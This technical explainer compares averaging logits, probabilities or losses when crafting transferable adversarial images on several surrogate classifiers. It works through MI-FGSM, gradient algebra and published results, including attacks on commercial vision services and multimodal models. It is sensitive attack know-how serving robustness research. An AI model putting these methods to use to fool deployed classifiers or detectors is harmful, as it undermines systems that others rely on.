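# Averaging logits, probabilities or losses when attacking several surrogate classifiers at once

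## Surrogate models, logits and the three places to combine them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. For example, a person still recognises a pug in an altered photograph that an image classifier labels a sea lion. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported such images for every deep network it examined. It also found that a relatively large fraction of the images made for one network fooled other networks, including some with a different number of layers and some whose training data did not overlap with the first network's. This is called transfer, and it makes adversarial examples a security problem.

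Transfer matters most to an attacker who cannot look inside the target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about them. Transfer lets an attacker use white-box methods against a black-box target. The attacker works out which pixels to change from the internals of a surrogate model, a classifier they have full access to, and then submits the altered image to the target. An attacker who trains the surrogate on their own data "relies somewhat on luck" (*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018), because not every image transfers.

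Using several surrogates at once makes the attacker less dependent on luck. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) reasoned that an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They tested this with five networks and 100 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. When they crafted images on a single network, the other networks still classified 5% to 39% of them correctly. When they crafted images on four networks together, the fifth classified at most 6% correctly, and the perturbations were smaller.

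That experiment is also the pattern for the hold-one-out test, the usual way to measure transfer. The experimenter holds out one model, crafts images on the rest, counts how often they fool the held-out model, and then repeats this with a different model held out. The test uses only photographs that every model already classifies correctly, so that errors can be attributed to the attack. More recent work often holds out the same models throughout. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted images on four convolutional networks and tested them on, among others, four vision transformers, which have a quite different architecture. Their results show that a high score on the surrogates is weak evidence of transfer. The baseline ensemble attack fooled each surrogate at least 99.4% of the time, but the transformers only 32.2% to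 67.5% of the time.

### From logits to a loss

An image classifier does not produce a label directly. Its last layer produces one raw number per class, and these numbers are its logits. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. To get probabilities out of logits $z$, the classifier applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p[c] = \frac{e^{z[c]}}{\sum_j e^{z[j]}}$$

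Here $p[c]$ is the probability of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and if one logit exceeds another by $d$, the first class is $e^d$ times as probable as the second.

The attacker also needs a single number to increase or decrease. In nearly all of this literature, that number is the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p[y]$ for a label $y$. The loss is zero when the classifier gives $y$ a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

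An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so the attacker takes $y$ to be the true label and raises the loss. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a label $y^\star$ chosen beforehand, so the attacker replaces $y$ with $y^\star$ and lowers the loss. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. With a single surrogate and an optimisation-based attack, Liu and colleagues got another network to output the chosen label for at most 4% of their images. In both cases the attacker wants to change which logit is largest, and the loss is a proxy for that. Two losses can therefore give the same answer about whether an attack has succeeded but different directions in which to move the pixels.

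The attacker must also keep the perturbation small, usually by changing no pixel value by more than a bound $\epsilon$, typically 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. This limits the perturbation's $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any pixel value.

### The momentum sign update

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction in one step. Taking many small steps fools the surrogate far more reliably, but the resulting image tends to transfer worse to other models because it is fitted to quirks of the surrogate.

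Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this by letting each step remember the earlier ones. Their method, MI-FGSM (momentum iterative fast gradient sign method), starts from the original image $x_0$ with an accumulated gradient $g_0 = 0$ and repeats two operations $T$ times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t) \rVert_1}$$

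$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The first line divides the current gradient by its $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and adds the result to $\mu$ times the accumulated gradient, where $\mu$ is a decay factor. The second line moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount $\alpha$, according to the sign of the accumulated gradient. With $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, the total change to any pixel cannot exceed the budget $\epsilon$. Implementations with other step sizes clip the image to keep it within the budget. For a targeted attack, the plus sign in the second line becomes a minus.

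Momentum helps a good deal. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, the iterated sign method fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images without momentum and 57.9% with it. The same benchmark uses MI-FGSM as the default engine for ensemble attacks, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. These settings affect the results. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) attacked Google's commercial vision service with images crafted on one surrogate and succeeded 23.6% of the time under the customary settings, averaged over five methods. Tuning the settings alone brought a reported improvement of 11.6%. A comparison of ways to combine surrogates therefore means little unless everything else in the attack stays the same.

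Two operations in the update make the overall size of the combined gradient almost irrelevant, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The first is division by the $L_1$ norm. Dong and colleagues included it because the size of the gradient varies from step to step, and a step with a large gradient would otherwise dominate the running total. The division also means that multiplying the loss by any positive number, even a different one at every step, leaves the attack unchanged. The second operation is taking the sign, which discards the remaining magnitude at each pixel. *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead uses graded weights that follow the raw ensemble gradient more closely.

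The relative sizes of the surrogates' contributions do affect the result, because the attacker adds the contributions before dividing. Suppose that on the first step, before any momentum has built up, surrogate 1 contributes +3 to a pixel's gradient entry and surrogate 2 contributes −2. The sum is +1, so the pixel gets brighter. If both contributions were a thousand times smaller, it would still get brighter by the same amount, but if only surrogate 1's contribution were halved, the sum would be −0.5 and the pixel would get darker.

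Surrogates usually disagree in this way. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular for most images. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, found extremely low similarity between the sign-processed gradients of different models on a sample image. When two gradients are perpendicular, the direction of their sum depends entirely on their relative lengths. If the lengths are equal, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). If one is three times as long as the other, the sum has a similarity of 0.95 with the longer and 0.32 with the shorter, and the attack is close to an attack on one model. Each surrogate's share, the part of the combined gradient that comes from it relative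 to the others, therefore largely determines whether the attack targets all the surrogates or mainly one.

### The three objectives

Suppose the attacker has $K$ surrogates. Surrogate $k$ turns the image $x$ into logits $z_k(x)$ and probabilities $p_k(x)$. It also has a weight $w_k \geq 0$, and the weights sum to 1. In most experiments every weight is $1/K$. The attacker can take the weighted average at three points between the image and the final loss.

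Logit fusion averages the raw scores and then applies one softmax and one loss:

$$L_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, z_k(x)\Big)[y]$$

Probability fusion lets each surrogate's softmax run first and averages the results:

$$L_{\text{prob}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(x)[y]$$

Loss fusion computes a separate loss for each surrogate and averages those:

$$L_{\text{loss}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \big(-\log p_k(x)[y]\big)$$

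With a single surrogate, all three reduce to ordinary cross-entropy. With several, they differ because averaging is linear but the softmax and the logarithm are not, so the order of operations matters. All three need about the same compute, since each takes one forward and one backward pass through every surrogate and the averaging itself takes almost no time.

Probability fusion is the oldest of the three methods in this line of work. Liu and colleagues used it in 2016 in their objective for targeted attacks; their untargeted experiments used a slightly different loss, based on $\log(1 - p[y])$. A year later Dong and colleagues proposed logit fusion, compared it with the other two, and reported that it did best. Many later attacks use it by default, including the baseline of Xiong and colleagues. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) first defines the ensemble objective as the average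 of the losses, then adopts the logit variant for its "simplicity and effectiveness".

### What each surrogate contributes

All three objectives depend on the image only through the surrogates' logits, so the gradient can be split into one term per surrogate using the chain rule and two quantities.

The first is the surrogate's Jacobian, $J_k(x)$, the table of partial derivatives of its logits with respect to the pixels, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. The entry in row $c$ and column $i$ is the rate at which the logit of class $c$ changes as pixel value $i$ increases. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the table has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Backpropagation, the routine also used to train networks, computes the product the attacker needs without storing the table.

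The second is the residual, $r_k = \partial L / \partial z_k$, the derivative of the chosen loss with respect to the surrogate's logits, with one entry per class. For a single classifier, the cross-entropy is $-z[y] + \log \sum_j e^{z[j]}$, so the residual is $p[y] - 1$ at the label $y$ and $p[c]$ at every other class $c$. A positive entry means that raising that class's logit would raise the loss.

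The chain rule then gives the combined gradient as

$$\nabla_x L(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(x)^{\top} r_k$$

where $\top$ marks the transpose, the table turned on its side so that a list of class entries becomes a list of pixel entries. Each surrogate's contribution is its residual, sent back through its own Jacobian.

Each surrogate's Jacobian depends only on the surrogate and the image, so at a given image the three objectives can differ only in the residuals. They may give a surrogate's residual a different length, which changes that surrogate's share, or distribute it differently over the classes, which changes which logits the attack pushes hardest. Under all three objectives, the entries of every residual sum to zero, because adding a constant to all of a surrogate's logits leaves the loss unchanged. A surrogate with a long residual can still have a small share if its logits barely respond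 to the pixels, because its Jacobian then has small entries and shrinks the residual.

The objectives have different residuals, so their first steps change the pixels differently. After that, the Jacobians also differ, because each attack evaluates them at a different image.

### A running example

A small example makes the differences easier to follow. There are three classes, A, B and C, and the image's true label is A. The attacker has two surrogates with equal weights, $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$. For this image, surrogate 1 outputs logits (6, 2, 0) and surrogate 2 outputs logits (2, 1, 0).

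For surrogate 1, the exponentials are $e^6 \approx 403.43$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, which add up to about 411.82. Dividing 403.43 by that total gives A a probability of 0.980. For surrogate 2, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to about 11.11, so A's probability is 0.665.

| | Logits (A, B, C) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
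| Surrogate 1 | 6, 2, 0 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Surrogate 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Both surrogates correctly label the image A and rank B second. But surrogate 1 assigns A about 55 times the probability of B, while surrogate 2 assigns A less than three times the probability of B.

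## The case for averaging logits

The original argument for averaging logits, from Dong and colleagues, is that logits "capture the logarithm relationships between the probability predictions", so a model built from averaged logits keeps the fine detail of every surrogate's output, and an attacker can easily find its weak points. The logarithm relationship is exact, because the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. In the running example, surrogate 1 gives B a probability of 0.018 and C a probability of 0.002. Both are close to zero, so the gap between them is easy to lose when they are averaged with another model's probabilities. In logits, B leads C by 2, which is as large as surrogate 2's lead for A over C. This detail is useful in an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, because the logits rank the candidates.

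The second part, that the weak points become easy to find, is a conjecture that Dong and colleagues supported with their comparison of the three methods. Logit fusion is also practical because the averaged logits define one ordinary classifier, so any attack written for a single model runs on it unchanged.

### The 2017 competition

Logit fusion became well known through a 2017 contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on a secret set of images. For each batch of 100 images, they drew the perturbation limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, and each program had 500 seconds to process the batch. An attack's score was the fraction of its attempts that succeeded across all images and defences.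 The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Dong and colleagues' team won both attack tracks by running MI-FGSM on fused logits, with a modified update in the targeted track. Their surrogates included adversarially trained models, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them. In the table, "ensemble-trained" means that a model was also trained on adversarial examples crafted on other networks.

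| Entry | Surrogates and weights | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untargeted | 1/7.25 each: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2, a ResNet v2, two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models, ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2. 0.25/7.25: adversarially trained Inception v3 | 10 |
| Targeted, limit below 8 | 1/3: Inception v3. 2/3: ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 40 |
| Targeted, limit 8 or more | 4/11 each: Inception v3, ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2. 1/11 each: adversarially trained Inception v3, two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models | 20 |

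The two accounts of the untargeted entry differ in one detail. Dong and colleagues list a ResNet with 152 layers, while the competition report lists one with 101.

The team's targeted win is not evidence about transfer, because the team saw no transfer in its targeted attacks and instead attacked models it expected the defenders to use. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won the successor contest, describe this approach in their report *CAAD 2018* as relying on white-box success.

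The untargeted win is better evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of averaging logits. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, averaged the losses of equally weighted classifiers and also applied random distortions to the image. He scored 0.777 against the winners' 0.782. Against the defence that best resisted each attack, Huang's images succeeded 34.1% of the time and the winners' 13.6%. Most entrants attacked ensembles with iterative gradient methods, and Sharma and colleagues thought that the winners did better because they used momentum.

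Dong and colleagues also tested fused logits outside the contest, on three held-out adversarially trained models. Images made with six equally weighted surrogates and 20 steps fooled these models 23.3% to 40.3% of the time. Their best results from a single surrogate, with 10 steps, ranged from 15.7% to 26.1%. But the six surrogates included other adversarially trained models, so some of the gain may come from using surrogates that resemble the target.

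### The same residual for every surrogate

The gradient of the fused loss takes two lines to derive. Write $\bar z = \sum_k w_k z_k$ for the averaged logits and $q = \mathrm{softmax}(\bar z)$ for the fused probabilities. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on $\bar z$, so its derivative with respect to $\bar z$ is $q - e_y$, where $e_y$ is the one-hot label, a list with 1 at the label $y$ and 0 everywhere else. Raising one of surrogate $k$'s logits by a small amount raises the corresponding averaged logit by $w_k$ times that amount. The residual and the input gradient are therefore

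$$r_k = w_k\,(q - e_y), \qquad \nabla_x L_{\text{logit}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J_k(x)^{\top} (q - e_y)$$

The bracketed term does not depend on $k$, so every surrogate receives the same error signal, multiplied by its weight. A surrogate's own confidence affects that signal only through the averaged logits.

In the running example, the averaged logits are (4, 1.5, 0). Their exponentials are 54.60, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 60.08, so the fused probabilities are 0.909 for A, 0.075 for B and 0.017 for C. Halving $q - e_y$ gives each surrogate a residual of about (−0.046, 0.037, 0.008). The true-class entry is the same for both, although surrogate 1 assigns A a much higher probability than surrogate 2 does.

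Averaging logits gives the attacker direct control over the residuals. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3, as in the targeted entry, produce residuals in a ratio of exactly 1 to 2 at every step, however confident either model becomes. A very confident surrogate therefore doesn't lose its influence on the attack just because its own loss is nearly flat, which is a plausible reason for the good transfer.

Even when the residuals are equal, though, a model with a larger logit scale tends to have a larger share, because its Jacobian entries are larger.

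### A geometric mean of the probabilities

Logit fusion is also a way of averaging probabilities. Each of surrogate $k$'s logits equals $\log p_k[c]$ plus a constant that is the same for every class, namely the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The averaged logit of class $c$ is therefore $\sum_k w_k \log p_k[c]$ plus a constant. The softmax exponentiates this and divides by the total, which cancels the constant:

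$$q[c] = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k[c]^{\,w_k}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k[j]^{\,w_k}$$

This is the weighted geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 across the classes. In the example, the geometric mean for A is $\sqrt{0.980 \times 0.665} \approx 0.807$. The means for B and C are 0.066 and 0.015, so the sum $Z$ is 0.888, and dividing 0.807 by 0.888 gives 0.909 again.

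With a geometric mean, one model can all but rule out a class by giving it a probability near zero. Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted surrogates, and one surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it one in a million. The ordinary average is 0.30, but the rescaled geometric mean is about 0.001, so the second surrogate almost entirely determines the result. In an untargeted attack, driving the true class's probability close to zero in one surrogate can therefore greatly lower its fused probability. In a targeted attack, one surrogate that gives the chosen label a probability near zero can keep that label's fused probability low.

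The veto weakens as the number of surrogates grows, because each surrogate's probability is raised to the power of its weight, and the weights shrink as surrogates are added. With two equally weighted models, a probability of one in a million from one of them multiplies the class's score by 0.001 before rescaling. With 20 models, the factor is only 0.5. In the untargeted competition entry, it would be 0.15 for any of the seven fully weighted surrogates and 0.62 for the adversarially trained Inception v3, which has a quarter of their weight.

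The identity also connects logit fusion to loss fusion. Taking the negative logarithm of $q[y]$ gives

$$L_{\text{logit}} = L_{\text{loss}} + \log Z$$

$Z$ is at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, and it equals 1 only if all the surrogates with positive weight output identical probabilities. The extra term, $\log Z$, therefore measures disagreement. In the example, the average loss is 0.214 and $\log Z$ is −0.118, so the fused loss is 0.096. An untargeted attacker can raise the fused loss by raising the average loss or by bringing the surrogates into closer agreement, and does best when all of them confidently choose the same wrong class. This is a stronger argument for logit fusion than the remark about logarithms, because a model outside the ensemble seems more likely to choose a wrong class if several surrogates agree on it.

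### How logit fusion became a default

The competition's rules required teams to publish their code, and later entrants built on it. Sharma and colleagues began with the winning untargeted attack on the same eight models and cut it from 10 steps to 7 to meet a tighter time limit. This version placed only seventh in a development round, and they won instead with a network trained in advance to produce perturbations. Fused logits still became a common baseline in research papers.

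Two papers from 2025 show how authors usually adopt logit averaging. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* proposes drawing a different random subset of surrogates at each step. It averages logits with equal weights in both its own method and the conventional ensemble it compares against. The method works with far more surrogates than the competition entries used. With MI-FGSM, the average success rate over eight targets was 93.2% when all 20 models were fused at every step, 88.4% with four drawn afresh at each step, and 72.6% with a fixed set of four.

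The experiments in the main text vary the kinds of surrogates, how they are drawn and the size of the pool, but always average logits. The paper justifies this choice by citing Dong and colleagues. Its displayed formula puts the sum outside the loss, which would be a form of loss fusion on scaled-down logits, but its algorithm averages the logits first. Anyone reproducing the attack should follow the algorithm.

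*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) introduces an attack that searches for regions where the loss changes little around the image. Its ensemble test averages the logits of two surrogates with equal weights, using pairs drawn from four networks, and cites earlier work for the method. Because the test compares gradient-based attacks on the same averaged pairs, it supports the new attack but provides no new evidence for averaging logits.

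The large 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not test it either. It compares eight ensemble attacks with one another, but does not compare averaging logits, probabilities and losses. The best of the eight, with an average success rate of 74.1%, maximises the average loss over models sampled around a single surrogate. This attack uses loss fusion, but its success may come from the sampling.

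Weighting the surrogates equally is a separate habit from averaging their logits, and Wang and colleagues call it suboptimal. Their own results give little support for this. The equal-weight baseline averaged 66.8%, and only one of the four more elaborate methods they cite as improvements scored higher, at 67.1%.

Logit fusion also requires all the surrogates to share a list of classes. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) attacks commercial models that take both images and text. Its surrogates are image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features instead of class scores. Position 7 in one encoder's output need not correspond to position 7 in another's, so averaging the outputs would make little sense. The attack computes a distance loss for each encoder and adds the losses using weights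 that change as the attack proceeds. Logit fusion is therefore a default for classifiers with matching labels, and attacks on newer multimodal systems may have to combine losses instead.

### When the average is wrong and most members are right

The main objection to logit fusion is that fooling an average is easier than fooling the models in it. Liu and colleagues expected images that fool many models to transfer, but an image can have a high fused loss without fooling many models. Suppose seven of eight surrogates put the true class 3 logits ahead of one wrong class, while the eighth puts that wrong class 22 logits ahead. The averaged margin is (21 − 22)/8, or −0.125, so the fused model misclassifies the image even though seven of its eight members classify it correctly. There is little reason to consider such an image a general adversarial example.

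Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, attacked ensembles built as defences, whose members had been trained not to share adversarial examples. The attack has full access to the ensemble and reweights each member as it runs, according to how easy that member is to fool. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it fooled ensembles of eight networks with averaged logits even when most of the eight still answered correctly. It worked against three kinds of defensive training.

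Defenders of logit fusion can reply that both the attack and the ensembles were unusual. Yu and colleagues wanted to fool the ensemble itself, so it made sense for their attack to look for the weakest members, which a transfer attacker with fixed weights does not do. They also attacked ensembles trained so that their members fail on different images, whereas a transfer attacker usually takes ordinary pretrained classifiers, which share many of their errors. Yu and colleagues also give a reason to prefer logits, since they blame the averaging of softmax outputs for hiding useful gradients from attackers.

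The shared residual helps here too. An untargeted attack normally runs for all its steps, even after the fused model first makes an error. As the fused probability of the true class falls towards zero, the true-class entry of each surrogate's residual grows towards that surrogate's full weight. In the running example, it would rise from 0.046 to almost 0.5 for both surrogates. A surrogate that still classifies the image correctly therefore receives as strong an error signal as one that the image has already fooled.

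Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this is enough in practice. Their eight-model attack, with 7 steps and a perturbation limit of 32, fooled two of its surrogates, Inception v3 on all the images and ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 on 98.5%. It also fooled NASNet, which was not a surrogate, on 92.9%. These rates would be hard to explain if the attack had mostly exploited one weak surrogate. However, the evidence covers only two of the eight surrogates, and the limit was twice the usual one. Dong and colleagues report success rates of over 99% for their iterative attacks on the fused ensemble, but these rates don't resolve the objection because they measure success against the averaged model, not against each member.

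Some targets average logits themselves, so an attacker needs to fool only the average, not most of the members. The defence that won the 2017 competition, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), cleaned the image for each of four networks, averaged their logits and chose the class with the highest score. The objection still applies when the target is a single hidden classifier, but the attacker holds every surrogate and can easily count how many of them an image fools before sending it.

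## The case for averaging probabilities

One overconfident surrogate can outweigh the others much more easily when logits are averaged than when probabilities are. In the earlier example, seven surrogates put the true class 3 logits ahead, but the eighth put a wrong class 22 logits ahead, so the averaged logits favored the wrong class. If these are the only two classes, each of the seven gives the true class a probability of 0.953 and the eighth gives it almost zero. The true class's average probability is 0.83, so averaging probabilities classifies the image correctly.

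The difference arises because a probability lies between 0 and 1, so a surrogate can never move the average by more than its own weight. These bounds also limit the probability that any surrogate can still give the true class after an untargeted attack. The averaged probability of the true class is at least $w_k\,p_k[y]$ for every surrogate $k$, so if an attacker with four equally weighted surrogates gets the average down to 0.05, none of them gives the true class more than 0.2. All four are then usually wrong, although with 1,000 classes the true class can still come first with a probability below 0.2.

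In their targeted attack, Liu and colleagues minimised the sum of $L_{\text{prob}}$ at the chosen label $y^\star$ and a constant $\lambda$ times the distance between the altered image and the original. In practice they set $\lambda$ to zero, because they found their optimiser stayed near the original image even without this penalty.

### A prediction worth attacking

A soft-voting ensemble also averages its members' probabilities, then predicts the class with the highest average. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) gave a Bayesian reason for predicting this way. The ideal prediction averages over all possible settings of a network's parameters, weighting each setting by its probability given the training data. Nobody can compute that average for a deep network, so they trained a few networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

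*Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) applies the same idea to transfer. It starts from an attack on the Bayesian average, which it approximates by the mean softmax output of several sampled models. If the hidden model were a random draw from the same pool as the surrogates, then for any fixed image, the surrogates' average probability for the true class would be an unbiased estimate of the hidden model's probability for that class, which averaging logits does not provide.

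The argument is weaker for a real attacker, because a handful of downloaded networks is not a random sample and the estimate becomes too optimistic once the attacker has optimised the image against those same networks. The Bayesian attack also doesn't appear to average probabilities, since Wang and colleagues describe it as maximising the average loss.

### Bounded but not always comparable

Probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, but a probability of 0.9 means the same thing in two models only if both are calibrated, meaning each is right on about 90% of the images to which it assigns 0.9. Doubling all of surrogate 2's logits in the running example would raise A's probability from 0.665 to 0.867 without changing the predicted label.

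Work on prediction suggests that this matters. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports results for ensembles of two to eight models on CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech clips. Each model used only one type of input. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size, and averaging raw probabilities gave the lowest. Averaging probabilities calibrated by dividing each model's logits by a constant tuned on validation data gave accuracy between the two.

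*HEDGE* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, averages the logits of five models for a related reason. The softmax maps large logit differences to nearly identical probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 10 logits gives a probability of 0.99995 and a lead of 20 gives 0.999999998. A model with the larger lead is much further from changing its answer, but the difference barely affects an average of probabilities.

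Neither result is about attacks, and an attacker with full access to the surrogates can calibrate them too. Still, both results weaken the claim that raw probabilities are comparable.

### The error signal under probability fusion

The gradient depends on how each surrogate's probability of the label responds to its own logits. Raising the label's logit raises $p_k[y]$ at the rate $p_k[y](1 - p_k[y])$, and raising the logit of another class $c$ lowers it at the rate $p_k[y]\,p_k[c]$. Multiplying by $-w_k$ and dividing by the averaged probability, as the derivative of $-\log$ requires, gives the residual:

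$$r_k = \rho_k\,(p_k - e_y), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{w_k\,p_k[y]}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j[y]}$$

The bracket is the residual that surrogate $k$ would have if the attacker used it alone. The factor $\rho_k$ is the surrogate's effective weight, which grows with the probability the surrogate gives the label. The effective weights sum to 1. If somebody picks a surrogate at random according to the weights $w_k$, draws a label from its probabilities and gets $y$, then by Bayes' rule $\rho_k$ is the probability that they picked surrogate $k$.

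The true-class entry of the residual has the size

$$\frac{w_k\,p_k[y]\,(1 - p_k[y])}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j[y]}$$

The denominator is the same for every surrogate, so each surrogate's signal is proportional to $w_k\,p_k[y](1 - p_k[y])$. This product is largest when $p_k[y]$ is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as $p_k[y]$ approaches 0 or 1, so a surrogate contributes little when its probability for the label is near either extreme.

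In the running example, the averaged probability of A is 0.822 and the effective weights are 0.596 for surrogate 1 and 0.404 for surrogate 2. Despite its larger weight, surrogate 1 has a true-class entry only 0.012 in size, against 0.135 for surrogate 2, because its residual is so small. Under logit fusion both entries were 0.046. The first step of the attack therefore depends mostly on surrogate 2, the less confident model, unless surrogate 1's logits respond much more strongly to the pixels than surrogate 2's do.

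This imbalance need not last. Suppose that an untargeted attack has pushed A's probability down to 0.01 in surrogate 2 but only to 0.6 in surrogate 1. The true-class entries are then 0.39 for surrogate 1 and 0.016 for surrogate 2, so the attack concentrates on the model it hasn't yet fooled. Logit fusion would still give both the same signal. This shift helps an attacker who wants to fool every surrogate, but it comes late if a surrogate starts out nearly certain. With equal weights, two surrogates get equal signals when their probabilities for the label sum to 1. If surrogate 1 stayed at 0.99999, its signal would match surrogate 2's only after surrogate 2's probability had fallen to 0.00001.

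Grefenstette and colleagues tested whether saturation was hiding weaknesses in their ensemble of four adversarially trained networks. When they attacked it through the averaged probabilities for 20 steps, it classified about 52% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their strongest attack that bypassed the softmax reduced this to 49.7%. When they rebuilt the ensemble to average logits and attacked that version, accuracy was 48.7%. Saturation therefore weakened the attack only slightly, and part of the gap may come from the stronger attacks running for longer. But individually the four networks classified only 49% to 79% of unaltered images correctly, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers may well saturate more.

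### The untargeted loss

When probabilities are averaged, switching from cross-entropy to the $\log(1 - p[y])$ loss that Liu and colleagues used for untargeted attacks changes the length of the ensemble's gradient but not its direction. If $P$ is the averaged probability of the true class, raising $-\log P$ moves the image along $-\nabla_x P / P$, and raising $\log(1 - P)$ moves it along $-\nabla_x P / (1 - P)$. Both are positive multiples of $-\nabla_x P$, because both losses depend on the image only through $P$. An attack that divides each gradient by its norm, as MI-FGSM does, therefore takes the same steps with either loss.

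With a single surrogate, the change prevents saturation when the model is confident in the true class, because the size of the true-class entry becomes $p[y]$ instead of $1 - p[y]$. In an ensemble, it cannot correct the imbalance between surrogates, because it multiplies every surrogate's entries by the same factor, $P/(1-P)$. In the running example, the entries grow from 0.012 and 0.135 to 0.056 and 0.627, and surrogate 2's is still 11 times as large as surrogate 1's.

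### Four models attacked, one held out

Liu and colleagues used three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet in their hold-one-out test, and gave the four surrogates equal weights. For each image, they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one.

| Held-out model | Targeted: chosen label ranked first | Targeted: chosen label in the top five | Untargeted: still classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
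| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% | 5% |

Images made with a single surrogate succeeded at most 4% of the time in the targeted test, but the ensemble images were more distorted, which might have explained their higher success rate. The root mean square deviation (RMSD), the typical change to a pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255, was about 30 for the ensemble images and 23 for the single-network ones. When Liu and colleagues raised the single-network distortion to about 31, the success rate still never exceeded 5%, so the gain came from using several networks.

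The results for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are probably the better guide to an unfamiliar target, because when a ResNet was held out, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. The targeted figures are not comparable with later ones obtained under the usual limit of 16 on the change to each pixel value, because that limit keeps the RMSD to at most 16, about half that of the targeted images here. The untargeted images had an RMSD of about 17.

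The images also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service with its own set of labels. The team judged subjectively that 18% of the targeted ensemble images received labels close to the target label, compared with 2% of those crafted on VGG-16 alone. The ensemble images again had the larger distortion.

How the attack was optimised mattered as much as how the models were combined. When Liu and colleagues took a single gradient step on the ensemble instead of optimising for 100 iterations, no model, including the surrogates, assigned the target label to more than 1% of the images. When the single-step attack was untargeted, the held-out models still classified 19% to 26% of the images correctly, at nearly the same distortion as before. Liu and colleagues suspected that the models' gradients were nearly perpendicular, so a step in the combined direction made little progress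 against any one model.

### A separate Adam update for each model

These results are weaker evidence for averaging probabilities than they first appear because of how Liu and colleagues used the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Liu and colleagues computed a separate Adam update for each of the four surrogates, with a learning rate of 8, and added the four updates to the image, rather than applying Adam to the combined gradient.

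On its first iteration, Adam moves almost every pixel value by the full learning rate, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Each surrogate's update therefore moved a pixel value up or down by 8, and the four updates together moved it by 0, 16 or 32. Multiplying one surrogate's gradient by 10 would have changed almost nothing. Separate updates thus largely cancel the effective weights $\rho_k$, along with differences in gradient scale between the models.

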